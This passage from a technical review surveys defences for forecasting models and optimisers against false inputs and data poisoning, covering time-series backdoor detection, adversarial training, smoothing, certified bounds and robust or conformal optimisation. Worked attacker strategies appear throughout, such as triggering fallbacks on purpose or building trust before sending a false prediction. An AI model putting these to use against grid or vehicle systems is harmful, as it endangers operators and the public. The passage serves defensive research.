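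Ma and colleagues also rely on secrecy, since the operator can choose at random how to divide the readings. Their test of an adaptive attacker was weak because the attacker changed only 40% of the readings but didn't try to make the shortened series produce matching forecasts. Someone who knew the method could search for false data that works for many possible divisions.

### Checking the training data

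Screening the training data starts with looking for outliers, because a poisoner's most effective records often have extreme values. It is harder to find a backdoor, a form of poisoning that leaves the predictor accurate until a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its inputs. Tests on ordinary data would not reveal the backdoor, so a demand predictor might work normally for months and then forecast far too little demand after a particular sequence of readings.

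In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) search for the false outcomes that follow a trigger rather than for the trigger itself. A predictor that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for each kind of input, so an attacker who wants to teach it a false response has to plant outcomes that differ on average from what would normally follow the trigger. The attacker can vary the individual examples, but the average difference has to remain, and every extra example makes it easier to find.

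The SafeTime method looks for unusual patterns that recur within one series or appear in several series at once. It compares these patterns with data from the same time of day on other days, so that it doesn't flag the morning rush hour as an attack. It then replaces the outcomes in each suspicious series with estimates from the other series, and the operator trains the predictor on the result.

The SafeTime defence identified 99.8% of the attacked series in tests on traffic, weather and electricity data. The researchers measured a backdoor's effect as the share of forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth with the trigger, minus the same share without it. SafeTime reduced this effect from 0.644 to 0.013 for BackTime, a well-known attack. When an attacker could run the whole defence on each set of false records before choosing one, SafeTime still flagged 351 of the 352 attacked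 series.

SafeTime sometimes flags series that weren't attacked. In one test with 21 weather series, it found all six attacked series but also flagged nine of the other 15. Even so, forecasts without the trigger became more accurate in most tests. SafeTime assumes that the attacker has altered only a minority of the series and that the others can predict them well, so a company with a single demand record couldn't use it. It also isn't designed for poisoning that leaves no recurring pattern.

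None of this shows which records lead to bad decisions. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (Zhang, Amin and Perakis, 2026) traces each record's effect through the predictor to the optimiser. In the two-hour factory example, forecasts of €49 and €51 lead to the right plan by a margin of only €2. A record gets a positive score if giving it slightly more weight in training would widen the margin, and a negative score if doing so would narrow the margin. When a forecast leads to the wrong plan, the method favours records that push the forecast towards the right plan.

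The method uses a small set of records known to be clean to score the training records, then retrains the predictor with more weight on the high-scoring ones. In a shortest-path problem with 100 clean records and 400 training records, 20% of them corrupted, it removed 39% of the regret that the corruption had caused. On random linear programs, it removed about 15%.

When the predictor was a neural network, repeating the scoring and retraining five times made decisions worse than leaving the records alone. A simpler version that scored and retrained once still helped. The method applies only to linear programs, and the experiments used random errors rather than deliberate poisoning. An attacker who wanted to spoil one future decision might add records that look harmless, or even helpful, for every case in the clean set.

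### After an alarm

Rejecting a suspicious input leaves the optimiser without a forecast, so the operator needs a replacement. Shi and colleagues try to repair the input. Their system finds a similar stretch of clean data from the same customer and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious readings. If it finds nothing similar enough, it uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent conditions will continue.

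Repairs can make the forecast worse, partly because some alarms are false. They made it noticeably worse in 5.4% of cases when the system repaired every rejected input, and in 2.1% when it repaired only those with a good match. During rare events, the system could repair only 55% of rejected inputs, and 9.7% of those repairs made the forecast worse. It is therefore least reliable in unusual conditions, when the operator may most need a good forecast.

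An attacker might set off an alarm on purpose to force the system onto its fallback. Suppose a heatwave will make tomorrow 5°F hotter than today, and demand rises by 2,600 megawatts per degree, as it does at PJM on hot days. If the attacker sends an obviously false temperature, the system rejects the weather data and falls back on a persistence forecast, which is 13,000 megawatts too low. To cause the same error without an alarm, the attacker would have to falsify the temperature by 5°F undetected. Many false alarms on quiet days could also persuade staff to raise the threshold, or keep them busy during the real attack.

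The response should therefore discard as little as possible. If one of three weather feeds looks wrong, the operator can use the other two. If the whole forecast is in doubt, the operator can work out one schedule from the suspicious forecast and another from the fallback, then compare the costs of being wrong. In the earlier two-generator example, running the second generator unnecessarily for an hour cost €2,000, while leaving it off when it was needed cost €100,000. If either forecast calls for that generator, running it has the lower expected cost unless that forecast is very unlikely to be right.

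Operators can also prepare before any alarm. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) estimates the shortest time in which an undetected attacker could cause damage. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes two warning levels based on how soon damage could happen. The lower level leaves time for precautions, and the higher only for more drastic action. If a spare plant takes eight hours to start, the operator would want the lower warning at least eight hours before an attack could cause a shortage. An attacker can't prevent such a warning just by evading the detector, because the calculation assumes that the detector has missed the attack.

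## Making the predictor harder to move

Some false inputs will get past any check, so engineers also try to make the predictor respond less to them. The usual method is adversarial training, in which they attack the model while training it and fit it to the correct outcomes anyway. This is a min-max problem:

choose ω to minimise the average of [the largest L(m(z + δ), c) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The problem in brackets is the attacker's, and the outer one is the engineers'. Training alternates between them:

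1. Take a batch of training examples and use an iterated gradient attack to find false inputs that do the most damage to the current model.
2. Compare the model's forecasts for these false inputs with the true outcomes.
3. Adjust the parameters ω to reduce the error.
4. Move to the next batch and design new attacks, because the model has changed.

Some of the protection can come without making the predictor less accurate on ordinary data. Suppose two thermometers normally agree, and demand rises by 2 gigawatts for every degree above normal. A predictor that multiplies the first reading by 5 and subtracts 3 times the second fits ordinary data perfectly, and so does one that adds the two readings. An attacker who can change each reading by one degree can move the first forecast by 8 gigawatts but the second by only 2. Adversarial training favours the second predictor, while ordinary training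 does not favour either.

Any further protection would make the forecasts less accurate. A predictor that responded by only 1 gigawatt per degree would halve the attacker's effect again, but on a day 10 degrees warmer than normal its forecast would be 10 gigawatts too low even without an attack.

### Training against the cost of the decision

If an optimiser uses the forecast, engineers can replace the forecast error in the inner problem with the cost of the resulting action:

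choose ω to minimise the average of [the largest f(x*(m(z + δ)), c) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

In the two-hour factory example, four attacks caused the same forecast error, but only one made the factory buy in the wrong hour. Training on forecast error treats all four alike, while training on cost concentrates on that one.

The inner search is harder because it needs the gradient of the cost, which for linear programs is zero almost everywhere. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, get round this with a substitute loss that needs no optimiser during training, but they designed it for ordinary training. Xu, Wang and Teng (2024), in *E2E-AT*, use quadratic programs instead, whose solutions usually shift smoothly with the forecast. If G(x*, ĉ) = 0 stands for the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker equations that the best plan satisfies, then

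dx*/dĉ = −(∂G/∂x*)⁻¹ · ∂G/∂ĉ

E2E-AT (end-to-end adversarial training) uses this both to design the attacks and to train the predictor. Xu and colleagues tested it on a 14-bus grid with 1,000 examples from an artificial Texas dataset. A neural network forecasts demand from the weather, a first optimiser sets the generator schedule, and a second corrects it once actual demand is known. Shedding load costs far more than surplus power, which costs more than generation.

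The table shows the average cost in the experiment's own units. The attacker may change each weather input by a share of its full range. Both adversarial versions trained with a budget of 0.03.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.01 | Attack of 0.02 | Attack of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, aimed at cost | 202 | 654 | 1,189 | 1,792 |
| Attacked inputs, aimed at forecast error | 437 | 654 | 886 | 1,126 |
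| Attacked inputs, aimed at cost | 239 | 449 | 705 | 1,022 |

Adversarial training on cost reduced the damage from the strongest attack by 43% and raised the cost on ordinary inputs by 19%. Adversarial training on forecast error gave slightly less protection and more than doubled the cost on ordinary inputs. Part of that increase may come from training on forecast error rather than from the attacks, but the study has no model trained on forecast error with ordinary inputs to compare against.

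Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. The version in the last row costs about 38 more in an ordinary period and saves 770 in an attacked one, so on average cost alone it is worthwhile only if full-strength attacks occur in more than about one period in 21. Xu and colleagues also trained a version with equal weight on ordinary and attacked inputs and a training budget of 0.02. It cost 203 without an attack and 1,247 under the strongest one, so it would be worthwhile even if attacks came only once in about 365 periods. But the same mix with a training budget of 0.03 cost more in both cases, at 228 and 1,435, so these figures are too erratic to support a precise choice.

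Xu and colleagues also trained predictors against errors in the electrical properties of the power lines, which the forecaster doesn't predict. Training against line errors of up to 5% lowered the cost under the weakest weather attack to 399, below every version trained on false weather alone. One possible reason is that shortages cost much more than surpluses, so a predictor trained on cost can reduce the harm from almost any disturbance by forecasting slightly too much demand, which acts as a hidden reserve.

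This takes much more computation than ordinary training. With seven attack steps per batch, each batch needs eight passes through the predictor and both optimisers instead of one. For 100 batches and 70 rounds, that is 56,000 passes instead of 7,000. Xu and colleagues used a known shortcut that uses each gradient twice, once to improve the attack and once to update the model. They repeat each batch seven times and cut the number of rounds, for example from 70 to 10, which brings the total back to 7,000 passes.

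The costs under attack in the table are lower bounds on the worst case, because a gradient search can miss more damaging inputs. For 15 examples, Xu and colleagues computed the exact worst case by writing the network and the optimisers as one integer program. The resulting cost was higher than any found by a 30-step gradient attack. Adversarial training still lowered the exact worst-case cost in these examples, but the calculation was too slow for a larger sample.

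### Robust trajectory prediction

Adversarial training is harder for models that predict the paths of road users. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that the simple version made ordinary forecasts much worse and gave little protection against strong attacks. They identified three causes and built a method, RobustTraj, to address them.

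These predictors draw random numbers to produce several possible futures, and the randomness obscures the gradient that the inner search needs. RobustTraj therefore designs its attacks using the most likely value instead of a random one. The attacked inputs also keep changing during training, and the model can learn to ignore its inputs. Cao and colleagues showed this with a model that completes a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. After training on attacked quarters, it drew digits that bore little relation to the quarter it received. To prevent this, RobustTraj also trains on unaltered paths and penalises the model if its internal summary of a path changes much under attack. The third cause was overfitting, which Cao and colleagues reduced by adding artificial paths that a real car could drive.

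The table gives the AgentFormer predictor's average error in metres on the nuScenes recordings, counting only the best of five forecasts. Where it shows a range, the researchers trained a separate model for each size of attack.

| Training | No attack | Positions moved up to 0.5 m | Positions moved up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.52–2.56 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
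| RobustTraj | 1.91–1.95 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

Against the half-metre attack, RobustTraj reduced the error by 46% and made ordinary forecasts about 3% worse. In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer with the 1-metre budget, designing better attacks during training cut the error under attack from 9.20 metres to 4.35. Adding the other changes lowered it only slightly further, to 3.82, but cut the ordinary error from 2.55 metres to 2.11, close to the undefended model's 2.05.

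The 46% comes from an attack that could move each position freely within the budget, whether or not a car could follow the path. Cao and colleagues also used the earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, which limits speed and acceleration. Under that attack, RobustTraj reduced the error by 18% with a budget of half a metre and by 34% with a budget of one metre. These smaller percentages are probably a better guide to what the defence would achieve on a road. They don't mean the defence failed, because the undefended model had less error to remove.

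Cao and colleagues then attached a planner that replans as the car moves. Under attack, the car crashed in ten cases with the ordinary predictor and in none with RobustTraj. They report this as a 100% reduction, but ten cases are very few. If the defended car still had a 10% chance of crashing in each of those cases, it would have about a 35% chance of avoiding a crash in all ten.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

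Later work has concentrated on randomised smoothing, which can protect an existing model without the effort of retraining it. The system adds random noise to the inputs many times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy and averages the forecasts. The noise tends to remove the effect of a false input that an attacker has tuned precisely.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing, which here meant averaging 20 forecasts, against attacks that a real car could drive. On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack of up to 25 centimetres raised the average error of a predictor called Trajectron++ from 0.12 metres to 4.99. Smoothing reduced this to 1.41, and also training the model on noisy inputs, with noise in the acceleration and steering, reduced it to 0.49. Without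 an attack, however, the two defences roughly tripled the error, to 0.34 and 0.38 metres respectively. A second predictor, ADAPT, improved slightly both with and without an attack.

The best type of noise depended on the model, and a bad choice could make predictions worse. Without retraining, large random changes to acceleration and steering doubled Trajectron++'s error under attack to 10.6 metres. An engineer would therefore have to test the defence on each predictor before relying on it.

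Averaging can also produce a forecast that matches none of the driver's likely actions. If an oncoming driver will either turn left now or wait, the average forecast has the car stopping halfway through the turn. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, sort the noisy forecasts into groups, average within each group and keep the groups as separate possibilities. In a test on 200 recorded turns, an automated car went ahead if the predictor gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. Both cars went in 7.5% of cases with plain averaging, 16.5% with averaging that discards extreme forecasts, and 2.5% with averaging within groups. These turns involved no attacker, so smoothing alone can make predictions overconfident.

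A less sensitive predictor may also be slower to recognise a real change. A predictor that ignores small movements would not stop the left-turn collision attack in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), and could make the attack easier.

### Certified bounds on the forecast

Testing a model with attacks shows only that those attacks failed. A certified bound is a proof that no change within the budget can move the forecast outside a given range. Suppose a predictor calculates demand in gigawatts from the temperature T as

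load = 50 + 2 · max(0, T − 20)

The reported temperature is 24, and the operator assumes it is wrong by at most 2 degrees, so T is between 22 and 26. Then T − 20 is between 2 and 6, and taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing. Doubling gives 4 to 12, and adding 50 gives a load between 54 and 62.

Many neural networks consist of the same two operations, weighted sums and maximums with 0, repeated over many layers. Interval bound propagation carries a range through them one layer at a time. If input k to a weighted sum may be off by r_k and has weight w_k, the sum may be off by

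|w₁| · r₁ + |w₂| · r₂ + …

Interval propagation is fast, but it gives wider ranges than necessary. Suppose a network computes h₁ = max(0, T − 20) and h₂ = max(0, T − 20) separately, and then load = 50 + 3h₁ − h₂. This always gives the same answer as the first formula. But interval propagation records only that h₁ and h₂ are each between 2 and 6, so it allows h₁ to be 6 while h₂ is 2, as if the temperature were 26 and 22 at once. It therefore gives a range of 50 to 66, which is twice as wide as the true one. Each layer can widen the range further in the same way. If every layer doubled the width unnecessarily, ten layers would make the range about a thousand times too wide.

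Splitting the problem narrows the range. If the software treats temperatures from 22 to 24 and from 24 to 26 separately, it gets ranges of 52 to 60 and 56 to 64, which together span 52 to 64 instead of 50 to 66. Other methods describe each unit as a linear function of the inputs, or find the exact range with an integer program that has a yes-or-no variable for every maximum. Forty undecided maximums allow about a trillion combinations, and Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues write in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) that such methods can't handle networks of the usual size.

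They use randomised smoothing instead, which needs no knowledge of the network's layers. The smoothed forecast is the median of the forecasts from noisy inputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has a length of at most R, the median must stay between two percentiles of the original noisy forecasts:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When R equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. In the demand example, with a temperature of 24 and R and σ both equal to 2 degrees, the values at these percentiles are again 54 and 62. In practice, the software estimates them from a limited number of noisy copies, so the estimates have some statistical uncertainty.

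Bahari and colleagues applied this smoothing to pedestrian forecasts. They used 100 noisy copies, and each forecast took less than a tenth of a second on a graphics card. For a predictor called EqMotion, smoothing raised the average error in the final position only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, and the certified worst case was 2.07 metres. The smoothed forecasts collided with another pedestrian's actual path in 10.6% of cases, but in 57% another pedestrian was somewhere inside the certified range. The bound is loose, so an attacker probably couldn't cause nearly that many false collisions, but the proof doesn't rule them out.

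The budget R was also very small, at 10 centimetres for the whole observed path of nine positions. An attacker who moved all nine equally could shift each by about 3 centimetres, whereas the attacks on RobustTraj moved every position by up to half a metre or a metre. Protecting against a larger R while keeping the same percentiles requires proportionally more noise, which makes ordinary forecasts less accurate.

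When a model predicts several possible paths, Bahari and colleagues certify the one closest to the path the pedestrian really took, which a car can't identify in advance. *TrajRS* (2026) distinguishes this from a stricter guarantee that every predicted path stays within a safe distance of the true one. A planner that considers all the paths would need the stricter guarantee. Both guarantees depend on the true path, so they can be checked on recordings but not while the car is driving.

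### From a bounded forecast to a bounded decision

A certified range for the forecast guarantees nothing about the action until someone checks it against the decisions the optimiser might make. In the two-hour factory example, the forecast prices are €40 and €60. A proof that neither can move by more than €9 guarantees that the plan stays the same, because the first hour will still be cheaper. With a bound of €11, the second hour could appear cheaper, and the factory might pay €120 too much.

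In the earlier example with generators of 90 and 30 megawatts, suppose a certificate correctly places the demand forecast between 84 and 92 megawatts. The attacker pushes the forecast to 84, and the optimiser, which uses only that number and adds its 3% reserve, leaves the second generator off. If demand turns out to be 92, the grid is 2 megawatts short even though the forecast stayed within the certified range. The certificate also covers only the effect of false inputs. If the predictor would have been wrong even with the true weather, demand may fall outside the range.

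An optimiser that planned for the whole range would have switched on the second generator. Engineers can train such an optimiser together with a predictor that outputs ranges, as in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2024). In that paper, solving the optimisation problem for every example took up most of the training time. Engineers can also use the range to limit which actions the system may take while it runs.

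## Optimisers that allow for a false prediction

A robust optimiser plans for a range of possible values instead of a single forecast. It chooses the action with the lowest worst-case cost:

choose x to minimise [the largest f(x, c) with c in U]

U is the uncertainty set, the range of values the optimiser allows for. If the prediction appears in a constraint, the action must satisfy that constraint for every value in U.

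The shape of the set matters as well as its size. The two-hour factory has to buy 10 MWh, and the true prices are €40 and €60. Suppose the set allows each price to be up to €11 above or below its forecast. The worst case for any plan is that both prices are €11 higher, which adds €110 to every bill. The cheapest plan stays the cheapest, so the robust optimiser does what an ordinary one would do. If an attacker changed the forecasts to €51 and €49, both optimisers would buy 8 MWh in the hour when the true price is €60.

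Now suppose the set limits the Euclidean length of the whole error to γ. The worst-case bill for buying x₁ and x₂ becomes

p̂₁x₁ + p̂₂x₂ + γ · √(x₁² + x₂²)

as Kurtz and van Parys show for linear problems in general. The last term is smallest when the factory splits its purchases evenly, so a larger γ pushes the plan towards an even split.

| γ | Plan with correct forecasts (MWh) | True cost | Plan with false forecasts (MWh) | True cost |
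|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 2 | €440 | 2, 8 | €560 |
| 15.6 | 8, 2 | €440 | 4.5, 5.5 | €509 |
| 40 | 6.9, 3.1 | €462 | 4.8, 5.2 | €504 |
| 100 | 5.7, 4.3 | €486 | 4.9, 5.1 | €501 |

The attack moves the forecasts by a distance of 15.6, so a set of that size is just large enough to include the true prices. Using this set cuts the loss under attack from €120 to €69 and costs nothing on an ordinary day. Raising γ to 100 saves only another €8 under attack and costs €46 on every ordinary day.

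Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, prove that the result a robust decision can guarantee is never better than the best result without an attack, and that it can only get worse as the assumed attack grows. A designer who assumes too small an attack will therefore think a decision is safer than it is.

### Setting the size from past errors

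Conformal prediction sets the size of the range from the predictor's past errors. Suppose an operator has 99 past days that the predictor didn't train on, and wants a range that contains the true demand 90% of the time. The operator sorts the 99 forecast errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 3%, the range is the forecast plus or minus 3%.

The method works because tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds for any predictor, however bad, and any distribution of errors. It requires only that the days are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

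An attacker breaks this condition by choosing tomorrow's error. If the Swiss demand forecaster's errors, which averaged 1.58%, followed a normal distribution, a 90% range would extend about 3.3% on either side of the forecast. Temperature changes of at most 1°F moved some of its forecasts by more than 5%, so the true demand could easily fall outside the range. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that a strong enough attack can reduce coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true value, almost to zero.

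If there is a limit to how much the attacker can change the inputs, the operator can restore the guarantee by widening the range. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes methods that do this for any change within a fixed limit. In the Swiss case, suppose the operator had proved that false temperatures could move the forecast by at most 8%. Adding this to the 3.3% gives a range of 11.3% either side of the forecast. At a demand of 8,000 megawatts, the operator would need to plan for about 900 megawatts more than the forecast, instead of about 260.

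Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration data too. If the calibration attack matches the real one, the cases are exchangeable again and the guarantee returns. An operator won't know the strength of the real attack, so Qian and Xing aim to keep coverage within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%. They show that, for classifiers, coverage stays in the band over an interval of attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves this interval upwards but doesn't widen it, so an operator who prepares for strong attacks gets unnecessarily wide ranges the rest of the time.

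Another approach is to adjust the range after every outcome. In the method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the operator starts with a target miss rate α and updates the rate a_t used to set each day's range:

a_(t+1) = a_t + η(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α at 10% and η at 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.5 points. If the rate falls below zero, the range includes every possible value, so another miss is impossible.

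This limits the number of misses even if an attacker chooses every forecast error. If the rate starts at 10%, there can be at most 103 misses in 1,000 days. But the attacker can choose which days they fall on, and about 100 misses would cover every severe heatwave in that time. The attacker can also make the ranges useless. Three misses in a row at the start would push the rate below zero, so the optimiser would have to plan for any possible demand for the next seven days. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a long-run average is generally the best guarantee available for arbitrary data.

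An attacker might also want to widen the range. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers that makes the set of possible answers as large as it can, without knowing the defender's chosen confidence level. A similar attack on a robust optimiser could raise costs by making it hedge too much.

### When the forecast has no known error bound

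Kurtz and van Parys call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but the only provable bound on its error is enormous, as with most modern machine learning. A robust optimiser that used this bound would have to guard against almost any error. If it guarded against a smaller set of errors, its guarantee would cover only those.

An older alternative is to minimise the largest regret over the set, which gives missed opportunities in good cases as much weight as losses in bad ones. The resulting plan can be a poor defence. In Kurtz and van Parys's example of placing a delivery hub, it cost more than trusting the forecast, both when the forecast was right and in the worst case.

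Their own method, globalised adversarial regret optimisation (GARO), compares worst cases with worst cases. For an error of up to γ, the adversarial regret of plan x is

A(x, γ) = [worst cost of x] − [lowest worst cost that any plan can achieve]

GARO chooses the plan and the smallest number M for which

A(x, γ) ≤ M · φ(γ) for every γ in a chosen range

The function φ sets how much extra loss is acceptable as the error grows. If φ is always 1, the plan's worst-case loss is at most M above that of an optimiser given the size of the error in advance.

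Suppose the factory's forecasts are €40 and €60, the error could be anything up to 100, and φ is 1. In this kind of problem, only the two ends of the range matter.

| Plan (MWh) | Adversarial regret with no error | Adversarial regret with an error of up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast: 8, 2 | €0 | €65 |
| Robust plan for γ = 100: 5.7, 4.3 | €46 | €0 |
| GARO: 7, 3 | €21 | €21 |

The method doesn't guarantee a small M. If no plan does well at every error size, M will be large, but the operator at least has a warning.

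Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on 25 problems in which a buyer chooses amounts of 50 items to reach a required total weight as cheaply as possible. They designed each plan using 4,000 random cost scenarios and tested it on another 1,000. With ordinary robust optimisation, very small uncertainty sets gave the best balance between average and worst-case cost. These sets contained none of the 5,000 scenarios, so the formal guarantee never applied. The plans probably did well because hedging spread the purchases over more items, as it spread the factory's purchases over both hours.

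When costs were normally distributed, most versions of GARO gave a better balance than the other methods, and a tighter guarantee for the test scenarios. When a few costs were extremely high, the versions that allowed more loss at large errors had low average costs, but their worst cases were worse than those of most alternatives. GARO took about six seconds per problem with normally distributed costs, while most of the other methods took a second or less.

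These experiments used random errors and had no attacker. GARO's guarantee covers only errors within the chosen range, which in the tests included 99% of the design scenarios. An attacker would look for an error outside that range. The method so far handles only predictions in the objective, so a grid operator couldn't yet use it to guard against false demand forecasts.

### Renting or buying under a false prediction

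Some decisions can wait until part of the truth is known. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) uses the example of a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying costs 10. The lowest possible cost is the number of skiing days or 10, whichever is less.

A skier with no prediction can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth, which always costs less than twice the optimum. A skier who fully trusts a prediction buys on the first day if the predicted season is ten days or longer, and otherwise rents all season. This is optimal when the prediction is right, but a skier who trusts a false prediction of a short season can end up paying any multiple of the optimum.

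Kumar and colleagues add a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the prediction. The skier buys on day 10λ if the predicted season is long and on day 10/λ if it is short, rounded up to a whole day. With λ at 0.5, these are days 5 and 20.

| Predicted season | True season | Best cost | Full trust | λ = 0.5 | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days | 10 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
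| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Long | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Long | 1 day | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | 100 days | 10 | 100 | 29 | 19 |

Consistency is the largest ratio of the skier's cost to the lowest possible cost when the prediction is right, and robustness is the largest such ratio for any prediction. Kumar and colleagues prove that consistency is at most 1 + λ and robustness at most 1 + 1/λ, or 1.5 and 3 when λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, an attacker who fully controls the prediction cannot make the skier pay more than three times the lowest possible cost. In the last row of the table, the skier pays 29, while fully trusting the prediction would cost 100. If the season lasted 1,000 days, the skier would still pay 29, while full trust would cost 1,000.

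Choosing the buying day at random improves the trade-off, because the attacker can't target a particular day. If buying costs far more than a day's rent, a randomised method with λ = 0.5 has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54. This assumes that the attacker doesn't see the random choice before setting the length of the season.

Waiting protects the skier. If the prediction was for a short season but the skier is still renting on day 19, the prediction was wrong and the skier should buy. A grid operator can likewise wait before turning on a plant that starts in ten minutes, but not one that takes eight hours. A factor of three is also a weak guarantee for an electricity bill, though much better than no limit.

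### Adjusting confidence as errors appear

The skier sets the level of trust once. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, describes a controller that keeps changing it. At each step, an optimiser plans a few steps ahead using a mixture of the prediction and a cautious default value:

input to the optimiser = w · prediction + (1 − w) · default

The weight w is the controller's confidence, from 0 to 1. When the true values become known, k steps later, the controller calculates how the mixture's error would have changed with w. It then moves w in the direction that would have reduced the error.

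In a simplified version, a single false prediction can remove all of the controller's confidence, w. Suppose the true disturbance is always 1, the default is 0 and the controller uses Li's step size of 0.05. At full confidence, a false prediction of 5 gives a squared error of (5w − 1)², which has a slope of 40. The update would lower w by 2, so w drops to its minimum of 0. The first correct prediction after that raises w to only 0.1, and each later one closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so w takes 22 correct predictions to reach 0.9. An attacker could therefore send one false prediction to make the controller discount the next twenty or so correct ones.

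Li tested the method on a simulated robot following a curved path for 200 steps, with k set to 5. The predictions of future disturbances were perfect for the first third of the run. Li added large errors on two of every five steps during the middle third, and none after that. A standard controller that always relied fully on the predictions became unstable. Li's controller reduced its confidence in the predictions almost to zero, and its cost during the attack stayed close to that of a controller that did not use predictions. Over the whole run, Li's controller had the lowest cost of the four tested.

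The errors in this test were random vectors scaled to a fixed length. An attacker who chose the most damaging direction might have done more harm with errors of the same size before the confidence fell.

### Earning trust before an attack

The controller recovered from Li's simulated attack even though the attacker began with a long stretch of perfect predictions. But the true values arrive k steps late, so the controller acts on the first false predictions before it has any evidence against them. A robot that drifts off its path during those few steps can return to it, but a car that fails to brake may already have crashed.

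Li proves that, for any sequence of predictions, the controller's total error exceeds that of the best fixed weight by at most a constant times √(Tk + k²), where T is the number of steps. When k is 5, lengthening the run from 200 steps to 20,000 cuts this bound on the excess to about a tenth per step.

Because the guarantee compares the controller with a fixed weight, it still permits heavy reliance on a false prediction from a source that is almost always correct. An attacker can exploit this by sending correct predictions and waiting for the right moment to send a false one. In the simplified example, suppose 99 predictions are correct and one is a false 5. The best fixed weight for all 100 steps is about 0.84. With that weight, the squared error on the false step is about 10, compared with 1 if the controller had ignored the prediction.

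Research on combining expert advice has studied this problem directly. Under the multiplicative weights method, a forecaster gives each expert a weight and shrinks it by a fixed factor after every mistake. Suppose an honest expert and an attacker start with equal weights, and each mistake halves an expert's weight. If the honest expert makes three mistakes while the attacker tells the truth, the attacker holds 89% of the total weight when it first lies. If the honest expert makes no more mistakes, the attacker still holds 80% at its second lie, 67% at its third and 50% at its fourth.

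Bayraktar (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, considers an attacker who looks at the history before deciding each time whether to lie. The ordinary multiplicative weights algorithm can't resist such an attacker, though a version that adapts its updates over time does better. According to *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020), when the forecaster's loss is logarithmic, the attacker does best by taking the largest immediate gain each time rather than saving up trust, because the damage from a lie outweighs the lost credibility.

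An attacker can therefore build trust with accurate predictions before sending a false one, so adaptive confidence is a better defence against repeated attacks than against a single one. Li also assumes that the controller eventually observes the true values, so an attacker who could falsify those as well might keep the controller's confidence high throughout. Capping w below 1 would be a sensible precaution when a single mistake could cause serious damage. The controller would lose some of the benefit of good predictions, but it would never rely entirely on one source, however accurate that source had been.

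### Paying every day for a rare event

The main objection to all these methods is that hedging costs money every day to protect against something that may never happen. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) says that algorithms designed for the worst case are often too cautious and can do poorly on average.

In the two-generator grid, an operator who wants protection against forecasts that are 13 megawatts too low must run the second generator whenever the forecast is between about 74 and 87 megawatts. Suppose that happens in 10% of hours, and the generator turns out to be unnecessary in nearly all of them. At €2,000 an hour, this protection costs about €1.75 million a year. The blackout in the earlier example cost €100,000, so the protection would have to prevent about 18 such blackouts a year to pay for itself, and few operators would expect that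 many successful attacks.

One reply is that hedging also protects against ordinary mistakes, which are much more common. In one of Kurtz and van Parys's test datasets, the costs of expensive items were more predictable than those of cheap ones. On that data, some versions of GARO had a lower average cost than a plan that trusted the forecast. The generator calculation should count every shortage that the hedge prevents, whether or not an attacker caused it.

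Hedging can also be less conservative if the uncertainty set suits the decision. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that standard conformal sets can be needlessly large or badly shaped because they are built without regard to how the optimiser will use the forecast. It proposes learning the shape from the decision problem. The joint training in *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty* has a similar aim, and on battery trading and investment problems it gave better results than separate training. Both methods still rely on exchangeable data for their coverage, so they do not make the hedge safe against an attacker.

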